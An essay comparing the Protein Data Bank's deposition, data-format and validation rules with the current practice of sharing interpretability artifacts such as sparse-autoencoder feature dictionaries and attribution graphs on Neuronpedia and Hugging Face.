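# What repositories of interpretability results could borrow from the Protein Data Bank's deposition and validation system

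## What protein structure archives and interpretability repositories hold

The Protein Data Bank (PDB) is the single world archive of experimentally determined structures of proteins and other large biological molecules. Researchers who determine a structure deposit it there with the measurements behind it. The archive's staff and software check the deposit, and anyone may then download it along with a report on its quality. Researchers in interpretability, a much younger field, study how neural networks, especially the language models behind chatbots, arrive at their outputs. They now share artifacts too, which are research products that others can load and inspect. The websites that host these artifacts require much less of contributors than the PDB does. Whether they should copy the PDB's rules depends partly on how similar their holdings are to the PDB's.

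### From a crystal to an atomic model

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and biologists want to know that shape because much of what the protein does depends on it. Most known structures come from X-ray crystallography. Researchers purify the protein, grow a crystal in which many copies line up in the same orientation, and aim a narrow beam of X-rays at it. The crystal scatters the beam into a pattern of spots, and the arrangement of the atoms determines how bright each spot is.

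Crystallographers work back from the spots to the atoms in several steps. According to RCSB PDB's *Crystallographic Structure Factors and Electron Density, Resolution, and R-value*, a guide from the archive's US centre, every spot has an amplitude and a phase, which together make up a complex number called the structure factor. The brightness of the spot gives the amplitude. Crystallographers estimate the phase indirectly, by adding heavy atoms to the crystal and comparing the two patterns, by tuning the X-rays to an element such as selenium, or by starting from a structure that someone has already solved. They use the amplitudes and phases to compute a three-dimensional map of electron density, then fit an atomic model, a list of positions for the atoms, into that map. The "structure factors" they later deposit are a processed list of measurements, with one line per spot giving its amplitude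 or intensity and often an estimate of the uncertainty.

Researchers then refine the atomic model. Software repeatedly calculates the diffraction pattern the model would produce, compares it with the measured one and shifts the atoms to reduce the disagreement. The R value expresses the disagreement that remains, and Rfree expresses it for measurements the researchers held out of refinement. How far refinement can go depends on the resolution, the size of the finest detail the measurements can show, given in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre). At about 1 Å every atom is easy to see. At 3 Å or worse the map shows only the general course of the chain, and the researcher has to infer where the atoms lie.

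Nearly every structure involves some inference. RCSB PDB, the US centre, warns in *Methods for Determining Structure* that the measurements are usually not enough to build an atomic model from scratch. Researchers add what they already know about the order of the amino acids in the chain and the bond lengths and angles typical of proteins. The centre advises users to confirm that the evidence supports the resulting model.

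Two other methods supply nearly all the remaining structures. In nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectroscopy, researchers put a protein solution in a strong magnetic field, probe it with radio waves to learn which atoms lie close together, and build a set of atomic models that each fit this information. In cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM), they image many thousands of single molecules in a thin layer of ice, combine the views into a three-dimensional map, and then fit an atomic model to the map.

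### The archive and its entries

The PDB began in 1971 with seven structures and held 260,724 entries on 1 October 2026 (RCSB PDB, 2026). X-ray crystallography accounts for 207,774 of them, electron microscopy for 37,303 and NMR for 14,849. The mix is changing fast. Researchers deposited 20,974 structures in 2025, and RCSB PDB's *Data Deposition/Biocuration Services and Archive Management* lists 53.1% of them as X-ray and 45.3% as electron microscopy.

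The Worldwide Protein Data Bank (wwPDB), a partnership founded by American, European and Japanese regional centres, has run the archive since July 2003. wwPDB's *2026 News* (2026) lists two later partners, the NMR archive BMRB (joined 2006) and the electron microscopy archive EMDB (joined 2021).

Each PDB entry has its own identifier and a set of files. According to RCSB PDB's *PDB Overview*, the main file lists the atoms and their coordinates, and records what the molecule is, which publication reports it and how the researchers determined the structure. Separate files hold the experimental data, which the wwPDB now requires, and the validation report, a standard quality report that the wwPDB produces for every entry. One molecule can have many entries, because different groups study it whole or in part, in modified forms, or bound to different partners.

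### Features and feature dictionaries

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, its working state for a token is a long list of numbers called activations. Anyone with a copy of the model can record these numbers, but they are hard to interpret because a single neuron responds to many unrelated concepts. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) say in *circuit-tracer* that this is because a language model probably has to represent many more concepts than it has neurons.

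The usual tool for separating the concepts is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features out of many. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, write it in two steps:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here x is the list of activations for one token, and f(x) gives a strength for every feature, with the function σ setting all but a few of the strengths to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction in activation space that belongs to one feature. Adding up the active directions, each in proportion to its strength, gives x̂, the SAE's reconstruction of x. In its basic form, training adjusts the weights to make this quantity small:

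‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second counts the active features. The researcher chooses λ, which sets how much error to accept in exchange for fewer active features. A transcoder has the same form, but it takes the input to a layer's feed-forward block, the part of the layer that processes each token separately, and predicts the block's output. Its features therefore describe a step of computation. The full set of features from one SAE or transcoder, together with its weights, is called a feature dictionary.

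Features have no names when training ends, so researchers have to work out what each one responds to. They run a large body of text through the language model, collect the passages on which the feature is most active, and usually have another language model write a short description of what those passages have in common. This description is called the feature's explanation. For example, Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing such features, includes feature 14,776 from a dictionary of 16,384 features for layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. Its explanation, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, is "references to Texas and related institutions or entities". The feature is active on 0.078% of tokens, or about one in 1,300, and makes Gemma-2-2B more likely to write "Texas", "Texan" or "TX".

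The explanations are guesses, however. A dictionary for layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B also has a Texas feature, and its explanation on Neuronpedia is about Texas law. That sounds narrower than Texas in general, yet the feature is active more than five times as often as the one in layer 5. The two features come from different layers, so this doesn't prove the explanation wrong, but it is reason enough to look at the underlying passages. Explanations of the same feature also vary with the language model that generates them. For one feature of Llama-3.1-8B on Neuronpedia, GPT-4o mini's explanation was about sentences that explain a document's purpose, while that of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about explanatory and instructional text in general.

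### Circuit graphs

A dictionary describes what a language model can represent at one place in its layers, while a circuit graph shows which features led to a particular output on a particular prompt and how they influenced one another. The most common kind of circuit graph is the attribution graph. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active transcoder features and the most likely next tokens, and each edge has a number that measures the direct effect of one node on another.

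Hanna and colleagues compute those numbers exactly by freezing the language model's attention pattern, which governs how information moves between tokens, and the scaling factors that keep activations in range. Both are held at their values on the prompt. Each feature's input is then a weighted sum of contributions from earlier nodes, and one backward pass yields all the weights leading into that feature. Transcoders never reproduce a block's output perfectly, so the graph also has error nodes, which represent the part of the output that the features missed. If much of the influence in a graph comes from error nodes, the graph may leave out an important mechanism.

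Their worked example is a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, for which Gemma-2-2B correctly favours "Austin". Hanna and colleagues computed the graph, labelled its features by hand and found features for Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin", as if the language model had first worked out the state and then its capital. The saved copy on Neuronpedia groups six features, from layers 4 to 20, under the label "Texas". To test this interpretation, Hanna and colleagues multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features, which they had found with a matching prompt about Oakland, to ten times their original value. The probability of "Austin" fell from 0.441 to 0.087, and "Sacramento" became the top answer at 0.303. This is good evidence that the labelled features represent the state, but weaker evidence that the graph is complete, since a graph could omit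 half the computation and still pass a test of the half it includes.

Freezing attention also means that the graph cannot show why the language model attended to one token and not another. In April 2026 Neuronpedia added graphs with nodes for attention, using a method from OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University. It added them for only one small language model, Qwen3-1.7B.

### Who publishes the artifacts, and where

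Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, is probably the biggest single release so far. Google DeepMind believed at the time that it was the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI lab. It covers every layer of the Gemma 3 language models, in five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Producing it involved training over 1 trillion parameters in total and storing about 110 petabytes of data, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025). The dictionaries are on Hugging Face, a general hosting site for AI models and datasets, in ten repositories, with one for the base version and one for the chat version of each size. In the repository for the 4-billion-parameter chat model, folders separate the dictionaries by type and by the place in the layer they describe, and each SAE has a small configuration file, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2*.

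Circuit graphs reached a wider public in May 2025, when Anthropic released the library that Hanna and colleagues describe. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) invited outsiders to trace open-weight language models, which anyone can download and run, through a Neuronpedia page that requires no programming. By June, users had made almost 5,000 graphs there, according to Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*.

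Neuronpedia is the closest thing the field has to a shared place to browse results. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created it, and its funders have included Anthropic and Open Philanthropy. Visitors can search more than 50 million features and other vectors from about forty language models, and Neuronpedia reports that the whole collection holds over five terabytes of activations, explanations and metadata. Its *Introduction* also lists 8.6 million individual neurons and more than 36,000 attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. Contributors include Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba, the nonprofit EleutherAI, and individuals such as David Chanin, who has published dictionaries for several families of language models.

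The counterpart of a PDB entry is a whole dictionary or graph, since researchers make and publish each as a unit. A feature is closer to a single amino acid within a structure, so the fifty million features and the PDB's 260,724 entries are counts of different kinds of unit. If every dictionary had 16,384 features, a common size, fifty million features would fill about 3,000 dictionaries. Many dictionaries are much larger, so the true number may well be lower. An interpretability archive would therefore have far fewer dictionaries to check than the PDB has structures, but each dictionary would contain far more than any person could read.

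### Comparing the two kinds of entry

*Validation of Structures in the Protein Data Bank* (Gore, Sanz García and colleagues, 2017) describes three groups of checks that the wwPDB's expert advisers recommended for every structure. The first group covers the atomic model alone, the second the experimental data alone, and the third the fit between the two. Interpretability artifacts can be divided in the same way.

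| | Protein structure | Feature dictionary | Circuit graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | Atomic model | Features and their weights | Features and their influence on one another |
| Data | Structure factors | Activations on a body of text | Activations on one prompt |
| Fit | How closely the atomic model reproduces the structure factors | How closely the features reconstruct the activations | How little the graph leaves to error nodes, and whether interventions have the expected effect |

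The comparison between the two fields is inexact in places. In interpretability, one interpretation often builds on another. An explanation interprets a feature, and an attribution graph takes its nodes from a dictionary trained earlier, so a flaw in the dictionary passes into every graph that uses it. Crystallographers face a milder version of this problem when they take their phases from an earlier structure, because they can then refine the new atomic model against new measurements. A person who makes an attribution graph normally uses the dictionary unchanged.

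A protein in a given state has roughly one structure. Loops may move and some atom positions may be uncertain, but *Continuous mutual improvement of macromolecular structure models in the PDB* describes most features of the archive's structures as well determined. If two entries for the same protein under the same conditions disagree badly, at least one is probably wrong. The same inference doesn't hold for the dictionaries of features that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn. McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs on the main stream of activations at four layers of every Gemma 3 model, using twelve combinations of dictionary size and sparsity at each layer, and repeated one combination from different random starting points. The SAEs for a given layer all describe the same activations, but a broad feature in a small dictionary often splits into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, and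 neither version is a mistake. An archive of dictionaries could therefore assess whether an entry is good for some purpose, but it would struggle to assess whether the entry is correct.

Crystallographers can also check a structure against known chemistry. Two atoms that sit too close together, or a bond of an unlikely length, are suspicious regardless of the diffraction data, because chemists have measured the same kinds of bonds in many other molecules. Nobody has a comparable list of the features that a language model should contain. Researchers tend to trust a feature more if they can explain it in a few words, but a language model may not compute in terms that people find natural. McDougall and colleagues note that researchers still don't agree on a reliable measure of an SAE's quality. Checks on the interpretation by itself are therefore likely to be weaker than the PDB's checks on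 a structure, so validation has to rely more on how well the interpretation fits the data.

Interpretability data are easier to regenerate than crystallography data. Some proteins form only poor crystals, and the X-ray beam damages the crystals that researchers do grow. Another laboratory can repeat the experiment, but it needs a new crystal and may not succeed, so the original measurements are lost if nobody keeps them. By contrast, running the same text through the same open-weight language model produces the same activations, apart from rounding differences. Visitors to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* can also type in a sentence and see how strongly a feature responds. An archive could in principle keep the instructions for regenerating activations and discard the activations themselves, which would save a lot of storage. The 110 petabytes behind Gemma Scope 2 are about twenty thousand times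 the size of Neuronpedia's whole collection.

However, the recipe for regenerating activations has to be complete, and often it can't be. McDougall and colleagues trained the base-model dictionaries on text from the same distribution as Gemma 3's training data, which Google has not published. Outsiders can generate similar activations from other text, but not the exact activations used to train the dictionaries. They can't generate any activations from a closed language model, and if the company that owns it deletes the weights, its activations become as hard to recover as the measurements from a ruined crystal.

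## Making deposition a condition of publication

A protein has too many atoms for a journal article to list all their positions. Articles on small molecules used to print the positions of all thirty or forty atoms in a table, as *The PDB and the ribosome* describes. In the early 1970s, researchers shared protein structures on punched cards, one card per atom. Even myoglobin, a small protein, needed more than 1,000 cards, according to *The Protein Data Bank*, a history by Helen Berman (2008), one of the archive's founders. Feature dictionaries are larger still. One with 16,384 features for Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 activations per token at each layer, contains about 75 million weights. In both fields, readers get the full result only if the authors share it separately. The PDB opened in 1971, but depositing both the atomic model and the data behind it did not become mandatory for all authors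 until 2008.

### From requests to a policy

Deposition was voluntary at first. PDB staff wrote to or telephoned researchers who had solved new structures and asked for their atomic models. This was practical because the field was so small that its members knew virtually everyone in it. In January 1976 the archive held 23 structures. Interpretability is at roughly this stage now, since contributors to Neuronpedia and Hugging Face publish their dictionaries voluntarily.

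Pressure to require deposition grew in the 1980s. Gene cloning, more intense X-ray sources and faster computers made structures easier to determine, and biologists outside crystallography began to want them. According to *The data universe of structural biology* (Berman, Vallat and Lawson, 2020), crystallographers themselves campaigned for the rule. Richard Dickerson wrote to colleagues and journals, and Fred Richards circulated a petition that almost 200 colleagues signed. Meanwhile, a commission of the International Union of Crystallography (IUCr), the field's international body, spent several years working out what authors should deposit and when it should become public.

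The resulting compromise was the IUCr's *Policy on Publication and the Deposition of Data from Crystallographic Studies* (1989). Authors were to deposit the atomic model and the structure factors when they published. They could ask the PDB to keep the atomic model confidential for up to one year after publication, and the structure factors for up to four. The commission accepted that researchers should have time to finish analysing their own data, but worried that valuable data would disappear if confidentiality had no time limit.

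Two of the policy's details matter for interpretability. First, the amount of data required depended on the paper's claim. A paper that only traced the course of the protein chain needed one position per amino acid, while one whose argument relied on atomic details needed the full list of atomic positions. Second, papers purely about methods were exempt, even if the work had produced structures. Many papers that introduce feature dictionaries are mainly about a new way of training them, so the same exemption in interpretability could leave a large share of the artifacts people want to reuse undeposited.

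The policy had little provision for enforcement. Authors had to state in the paper that they had deposited their data, and the commission could only urge other publishers' journals to adopt the policy.

### What journals and funders did with it

Most journals adopted the 1989 guidelines, at least in part. Few had required any deposition before then, but a decade later almost all required the atomic model, according to *Deposition and release of macromolecular structural data* (Baker and Saenger, 1999). Many still did not ask for structure factors, and some never checked whether authors had deposited anything. This probably explains why Berman and colleagues describe depositing structure factors as optional under the guidelines, although the text covers them.

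The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, adopted the IUCr policy for its grants in 1992, but that didn't close the gaps either. In his 1990s letter *Making protein structure coordinates available*, Alexander Wlodawer reported papers without deposited atomic models in *Cell*, *Nature*, *Nature Structural Biology* and *Biochemistry*. He wrote to the editors. The editors of *Cell* and *Nature* did not reply, but the other two journals' editors did, and the missing models reached the PDB. Wlodawer thought the problem would disappear if the major journals turned away authors who had failed to deposit after an earlier paper.

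By then crystallographers were arguing about the delays. Bloom, Wlodawer and colleagues (1998), in *Immediate Release of Crystallographic Data*, pointed out that solving a structure now often took less time than the one-year hold, which had made sense when the work took years. They proposed that the PDB release atomic models on publication. Several leading journals made this a condition of publication that year, and the PDB added a "release on publication" option to its deposition software. Sussman (1998), in *Protein Data Bank Deposits*, reported that depositors using the new software requested a fixed hold for fewer than 22% of entries, down from more than 75% of new entries a year earlier.

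The drop is a little less impressive than it looks. The January letter, which Sussman also signed, put the share of entries not released immediately at nearly half, and some depositors may have chosen a fixed hold earlier only because the software offered no option between that and immediate release. Still, most depositors accepted the new terms within months. NIH (1999) then stopped allowing its grantees the one-year hold for atomic models, and IUCr (2000) cut the longest delay for both atomic models and structure factors to six months after publication.

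### How much difference the rules made

The PDB grew from 507 structures at the end of 1990 to 13,589 at the end of 2000. *Impact of structural biologists and the Protein Data Bank on small-molecule drug discovery and development* lists five technical advances from the same period that made structures much easier to determine, so the growth would have been large whatever journals required.

Structure factors are a better test because every X-ray structure comes with them, so laboratory progress alone wouldn't explain a rise in the share of authors who deposit them. Jiang, Abola and Sussman (1999), in *Deposition of structure factors at the Protein Data Bank*, counted deposits year by year when few journals insisted on them. Wlodawer (2007), in *Deposition of structural data redux*, estimated what was missing after the IUCr had adopted a firm requirement for its own journals that was also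 a template for others. Joosten, Soueidan and colleagues (2013), in *Timely deposition of macromolecular structures is necessary for peer review*, looked again after the archive itself had begun to refuse entries without structure factors.

| Deposited in | Entries with structure factors | Who insisted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25% | Few journals | Jiang and colleagues |
| 1997 | 63% | Few journals | Jiang and colleagues |
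| 1998, to 24 November | 54% | Few journals | Jiang and colleagues |
| 2000 to 2006 | About 80%, not counting those still on hold | Journals, unevenly | Wlodawer |
| 2011 to 2013 | 99.8% | The archive | Joosten and colleagues |

Encouragement and better software helped considerably. Jiang and colleagues attribute part of the rise after 1994 to a web tool that made uploading easy. But the share fell back in 1998, and uneven enforcement by journals left about a fifth of the data unavailable. Without the measurements, other researchers can't properly check an atomic model. Wlodawer gave an embarrassing example from his own work. He and his colleagues had refined a small protein at 1 Å, an exceptional resolution at the time, but deposited only the atomic model. When others later asked for the structure factors, nobody on the team had kept a copy.

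In the same letter, Wlodawer wrote that journals "carry a big stick" because they decide which papers to accept, while the PDB could not force anyone to deposit. He still wanted the PDB to reject atomic models that came without structure factors. The wwPDB did so within about a year. wwPDB (2007) announced that from 1 February 2008 depositors would have to supply structure factors for crystal structures and restraints for NMR structures. Restraints are the limits on distances and angles that researchers infer from NMR measurements.

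The wwPDB could impose this requirement because journals already required papers to have a PDB identifier, and only the wwPDB issued them. In 1975, before journals required identifiers, the same requirement would probably have left the archive with fewer structures.

The wwPDB later extended the rule to other kinds of data. It has required NMR chemical shifts, which are the resonance frequencies measured for individual atoms, since 6 December 2010, according to its original announcement (wwPDB, 2010). Gore and colleagues also give 2010, but the deposition policy (wwPDB, 2025) gives 6 December 2020, which is almost certainly a typing error. Cryo-EM maps have been required since 5 September 2016.

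### An identifier now, release later

Authors accepted all this partly because depositing a structure doesn't mean publishing it at once. When an author completes a deposition, the software assigns an identifier that the author can put in the manuscript. The author then chooses whether the files will be released as soon as they are ready, on publication, or on a set date. Until release, the wwPDB gives the files only to the entry's authors, not even to a journal's referees. The public can see that an entry exists and what its status is, but the authors can hide its title and their names.

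An entry can now stay confidential for at most one year from the day of deposition, whereas the 1989 policy counted from publication. After ten months the wwPDB asks the authors what they want to do, and at the end of the year they must release the entry or withdraw it. If a paper appears sooner, even as a preprint posted online before peer review, the wwPDB releases the entry. Staff also search new papers for PDB identifiers and compare titles and author lists with those of waiting entries, so they don't rely on authors to report a publication. The wwPDB releases the atomic model and the experimental data together, so nobody can publish a structure and withhold the evidence for it.

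Depositors have used these protections heavily. In 2013 Joosten and colleagues found that about two thirds of the entries awaiting release had a hidden amino acid sequence, which kept competitors from seeing what the depositors were working on. Even so, about a third of 2012 structures with a known submission date reached the PDB only after the paper had gone to the journal. Between 2000 and 2012, deposition came after submission for 69% of the *Nature* papers with available dates, but for only 5% of those in *Proteins*, which told authors in one plain sentence to deposit at submission. Competition for prominent results may explain some of that gap, but the clear instruction probably helped.

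### Who could enforce a rule in interpretability

Machine learning conferences fill the role of journals, and their requirements have been modest. In 2025, NeurIPS, one of the largest, included a checklist with every paper. Authors had to state whether they had released their code and data, but they could answer no. Reviewers could not reject a paper for missing code alone unless the code was central to its contribution. ICLR, another large conference, encouraged authors to add a reproducibility statement. Neither conference required authors to deposit feature dictionaries or circuit graphs in an archive.

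NeurIPS was stricter with papers whose main contribution was a dataset, and in 2025 it required their authors to host the dataset online and describe it in a standard machine-readable format. A feature dictionary that its authors present as a resource for others is a similar kind of contribution, so a conference could extend the requirement to it. The conference could also follow Baker and Saenger's recommendation that journals withhold final acceptance until authors supply their deposition identifiers, and a program could check in a fraction of a second that an identifier exists.

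Conferences can't require deposition for everything, though. Anthropic could release its circuit-tracing library, and Google DeepMind could release Gemma Scope 2, without a conference's permission. Most of the graphs that users have made on Neuronpedia probably never supported a paper.

Funders can require deposition of some of this work without waiting for a publication. The US National Institute of General Medical Sciences set such a condition for the Protein Structure Initiative, a programme of dedicated research centres. Its *Policy on Release of Structures* gave the centres four weeks after completing a structure to deposit it with its structure factors, and allowed no holds. Funders of interpretability research could write a similar condition into their grants, but they would have to check compliance, and Wlodawer doubted that funding agencies would ever track individual depositions.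 A deadline that runs from completion is also easier to enforce on a few large centres than on scattered small grants, where only the researcher knows when a dictionary is finished.

When large AI companies pay for their own work, only a rule they adopt voluntarily can require them to deposit the results. They have released a good deal without such a rule, but a company that chooses each release can leave out the dictionaries that turned out badly, which are useful to anyone trying to learn how often the method fails.

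The hosting sites currently have the least power, and much less than the wwPDB had in 2008. If Neuronpedia refused dictionaries without supporting data, contributors could put the files on Hugging Face or their own websites and lose little, because no conference asks for a Neuronpedia identifier.

### Objections from competition, misuse and cost

Crystallographers feared that rivals would exploit their data before they could. Wlodawer recalled distinguished colleagues warning him that compulsory deposition "will destroy structural biology as we know it". By 2007 deposition was routine. The fear had some basis, since Joosten and colleagues say they lost out when a competitor learned of a deposit and rushed to submit a paper. The case for a long delay before release is weaker in interpretability. Crystallographers' original justification was that each structure took years of work, and nobody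 spends years on a single attribution graph. A large suite of dictionaries can be expensive to train, so its makers have a better claim to a period of exclusive use.

Machine-learning researchers might not get much from the PDB's terms, because they often post a preprint before or during review, and under the wwPDB's rule the preprint would end the hold. The option to hide names could be more useful to them, because reviewers at the main machine-learning conferences aren't shown who wrote the papers. The wwPDB doesn't give reviewers anonymous access, so an archive that wanted to offer it would need to go further than the wwPDB does.

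The PDB's terms are less help with misuse. Someone could apply the kind of intervention that changed Gemma-2-2B's answer from Austin to Sacramento to features that make a language model refuse dangerous requests. For an open-weight model, withholding a dictionary offers limited protection, since a capable attacker can train another or alter the model directly, but it may still deter people who lack the skill or computing power. A one-year hold only postpones the problem. Addressing it would require permanent restrictions on some entries, which the PDB doesn't have, since every entry on hold is eventually released or withdrawn. Dictionaries for closed models raise other difficulties, but outsiders can't run them without the company's weights.

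Small groups worry more than large ones about the cost of depositing, but the PDB's experience is encouraging. Its staff built the upload tool and wrote a program to convert structure factors from the common software packages into one standard format, and deposits rose well before the archive made them compulsory. A dictionary with 75 million weights is cheap to store and quick to upload, since it takes up about 300 megabytes at standard 32-bit precision. Activations are much bulkier, but instructions for regenerating them are often enough. Depositors also gain a backup. Jiang and colleagues noticed that one of the most popular uses of the archived structure factors was to replace copies that crystallographers had mislaid.

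Work that appears only as a blog post is the hardest case. The wwPDB releases an entry when a preprint appears because it accepts that a result can become public without peer review, and an interpretability archive could treat a blog post the same way. But that rule only affects results already in the archive. The Protein Data Bank (1999) reported in its newsletter that companies had deposited structures without publishing papers on them, but they did so voluntarily. Baker and Saenger worried that if the terms became too strict, companies would stop publishing or move to journals without a deposition rule. They concluded that a complete archive with some entries briefly hidden was arguably worth more to science than an incomplete one. Interpretability researchers can avoid a deposition rule even more easily, because they lose less prestige by publishing on a blog than a crystallographer would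 have lost by publishing in an obscure journal.

### Whether the rule carries over

The rule can also apply to published papers that depend on a particular dictionary or graph. Conferences could require an archive identifier before final acceptance, including for methods papers that offer a dictionary for reuse. The archive could keep the entry confidential until the paper or preprint appears, for at most a year. A few months would be enough for most graphs.

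Starting with a mandate would be a mistake, however, because no archive yet issues identifiers that conferences recognise, and researchers would mostly upload their files to scattered places. The PDB had been running for eighteen years before the IUCr adopted its policy, and for thirty-seven before it refused atomic models without data. Interpretability needn't take as long, since uploading a file is easier than posting a box of punched cards, but it still seems right to build an archive that people find worth using first, then have funders and conferences set conditions, and only then have the archive refuse incomplete deposits. Even then, the rule would not bind a company that pays for its own research and publishes it on its own website. The archive would still have to ask for that work, as the PDB's staff asked for deposits in the 1970s.

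## Deciding what a deposit must contain

An archive that refuses incomplete deposits has to define what a complete deposit contains. The PDB's definition covers the sample, the experiment, the measurements and the people responsible, as well as the structure. Neuronpedia requires a circuit graph to include little more than the data its website needs to draw it.

### What the PDB requires

For a structure solved by X-ray crystallography, the wwPDB's deposition policy requires:

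- an atomic model, with a position for every atom and a B factor, which expresses how blurred that position is
- the composition of the sample, including the sequence of each chain and the organism it came from
- a description of the experiment and of the steps that led from the measurements to the atomic model
- the structure factors, or the spot intensities
- contact details for the authors, including the principal investigator, who heads the research group

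The principal investigator is responsible for the list of authors and has the final say if the authors disagree about the entry. Since September 2021, the wwPDB has published the principal investigator's name and email address when it releases an entry. Students and postdocs change jobs, so an archive that recorded only the uploader would soon have nobody to contact about many of its entries.

The wwPDB doesn't require the diffraction images from which software extracts the structure factors. It asks for them only if researchers processed their data in an unconventional way, in which case the images go to a separate archive and the PDB entry links to them. The images are bulky, and the structure factors are enough to test an atomic model. An interpretability archive could likewise require only what is needed to check a result and make the rest optional.

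The wwPDB's directors can also make an exception for a structure whose underlying measurements no longer exist, if the structure was described in a peer-reviewed paper before 2008 and includes a molecule the archive lacks.

### A shared dictionary of terms

A computer can't do much with this information if every laboratory writes it differently. The PDB therefore uses a text format called PDBx/mmCIF, in which every value has a label and a public dictionary defines each label. In an example from *Worldwide Protein Data Bank biocuration supporting open access*, the label `_entity_src_gen.pdbx_gene_src_scientific_name` marks the scientific name of the source organism, such as *Mus musculus* for a mouse protein.

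Besides defining terms, the dictionary can make an item mandatory, limit it to a range or a list of permitted terms, and tie it to another item (Westbrook, Young and colleagues, 2022, *PDBx/mmCIF Ecosystem*). A program called CifCheck then compares a file with the dictionary. For example, if a file assigns an atom to a chain that the file doesn't list, CifCheck can find the mismatch using the dictionary alone. The dictionary also fixes the unit for every physical quantity, which programmers accepted "if not always cheerfully", according to *Applied and implied semantics in crystallographic publishing*. Without fixed units, a program that checks bond lengths in ångströms could receive lengths in nanometres and report that every bond was a tenth of its proper length.

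Crystallographers approved the first version of the dictionary in 1997, but the PDB's older format, based on 80-column punched cards, stayed in use for years because so much software could read it. A file in the older format could hold only 62 chains and 99,999 atoms, so researchers who solved the whole protein shell of HIV would have had to split it into 25 files, each with its own identifier. The wwPDB made PDBx/mmCIF its master format in 2014 and required it for crystallographic deposits in 2019. By then refinement software could write most of the file. Phenix's *Crystallographic Structure Deposition* describes a program that adds the protein's sequence to the output of refinement, so researchers don't have to type in the other fields by hand.

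The wwPDB is still tightening its deposition rules. From February 2027, it will accept NMR data only as a single file in one of two standard formats, and the atomic model only in PDBx/mmCIF, according to RCSB PDB's *Harmonization of NMR Data Deposition* (2026). Depositors with files in other formats can use a conversion service that handles eleven chemical shift formats and twelve restraint formats.

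*Protein Data Bank (PDB) Archive* (Young, 2026) reports that the wwPDB expects to run out of four-character identifiers, such as 1ABC, by 2028. From about 21 July 2027, the wwPDB will release entries only under twelve-character identifiers, such as pdb_1000axyz, which the old file format can't hold. The "pdb_" prefix should also help software find PDB identifiers in papers, since a four-character code is easy to confuse with other text.

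A field can start a dictionary before its methods are settled. Cryo-EM researchers drafted their terms in the early 2000s, when the method was much less common, and revised them at a series of workshops, according to *Evolving data standards for cryo-EM structures*. The wwPDB still updates the whole dictionary once or twice a month, mostly to add permitted terms. It also holds new deposits to stricter rules than old ones, for example by offering a fixed list of terms where older entries have free text.

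Interpretability will need at least as much flexibility. Lin (2025) recalls in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that Neuronpedia's database structure had been changing significantly from week to week before its code became public. In May 2026 the site invited contributions of natural language autoencoders, a new kind of artifact that translates activations directly into sentences and has no list of features. A dictionary for the field should probably have a small core of items that apply to every artifact, such as the language model and the layer, and an extension for each kind of artifact.

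### What Neuronpedia requires of a circuit graph

Neuronpedia already has the beginnings of such a dictionary. Neuronpedia's *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators* sets out a schema, a machine-readable list of rules for the files that hold attribution graphs. Each file needs metadata, a list of nodes, a list of edges and a section for the saved view. Within the metadata, only four fields are compulsory:

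- `slug`, a short name for the graph
- `scan`, which identifies the language model
- `prompt_tokens`, the prompt divided into tokens
- `prompt`, the same prompt as ordinary text

The description of the `scan` field mentions both the language model and the transcoders, but Neuronpedia uses the field only to identify the language model, and the example value is "gemma-2-2b". Links to the transcoders are optional, as are the creator's name, the version of the software that generated the graph and the settings used to prune it. The schema has no field for a faithfulness score or intervention results. It allows extra fields, so a researcher could add a score, but without an agreed label, programs couldn't reliably find it.

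The rules check only the file's format. A graph with empty lists of nodes and edges would pass. A graph with every error node removed would also pass, because each node's type is free text and "mlp reconstruction error" is only one of the examples.

Some mistakes of substance would also get through. If a graph relies on feature pages already on Neuronpedia, each node needs a single number that combines the layer with the feature's position in the dictionary:

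n = (layer + feature)(layer + feature + 1)/2 + feature

For feature 14,110 in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, n is 99,849,625. If an uploader forgets the formula and enters 14,110, the file still passes because the schema requires only a whole number. But 14,110 decodes to feature 82 of layer 85, and Gemma-2-2B has only 26 layers. The node also has a separate field for its layer, so a rule that tied the two fields together, as PDBx/mmCIF ties an atom to its chain, would catch the error.

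*Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) explains that the schema was meant to let Neuronpedia save and display graphs properly, so none of this makes it a bad schema. It is open to graphs from any software, but an archive would need to add rules for checking those graphs.

An archive would also need its own copy of everything a graph depends on. Neuronpedia lets uploaders keep the details of their features, including the passages that activate them, on their own servers, which can shut down. The interpretability company Goodfire, for example, had shut down the public interface for its Llama 3 SAE by February 2026, according to a note on its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*. If an uploader's server closed, the graph would still have its nodes and edges, but readers could no longer check the feature labels against those passages.

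### What comes with an SAE today

SAEs often come with better records than graphs do, because the training software writes the records automatically. SAELens, a widely used library, saves its settings in a file called `cfg.json`. Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders* lists the main settings, including the language model's name, the hook point (the exact place in the model where the software reads activations), the training text, the number of tokens and the random seed. For example, Hugging Face's *sae_lens_final / cfg.json* lists GPT-2 Small as the language model, `blocks.8.hook_resid_pre` as the hook point, and a tokenized copy of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, as the training text. A similar file on Hugging Face also gives the SAELens version.

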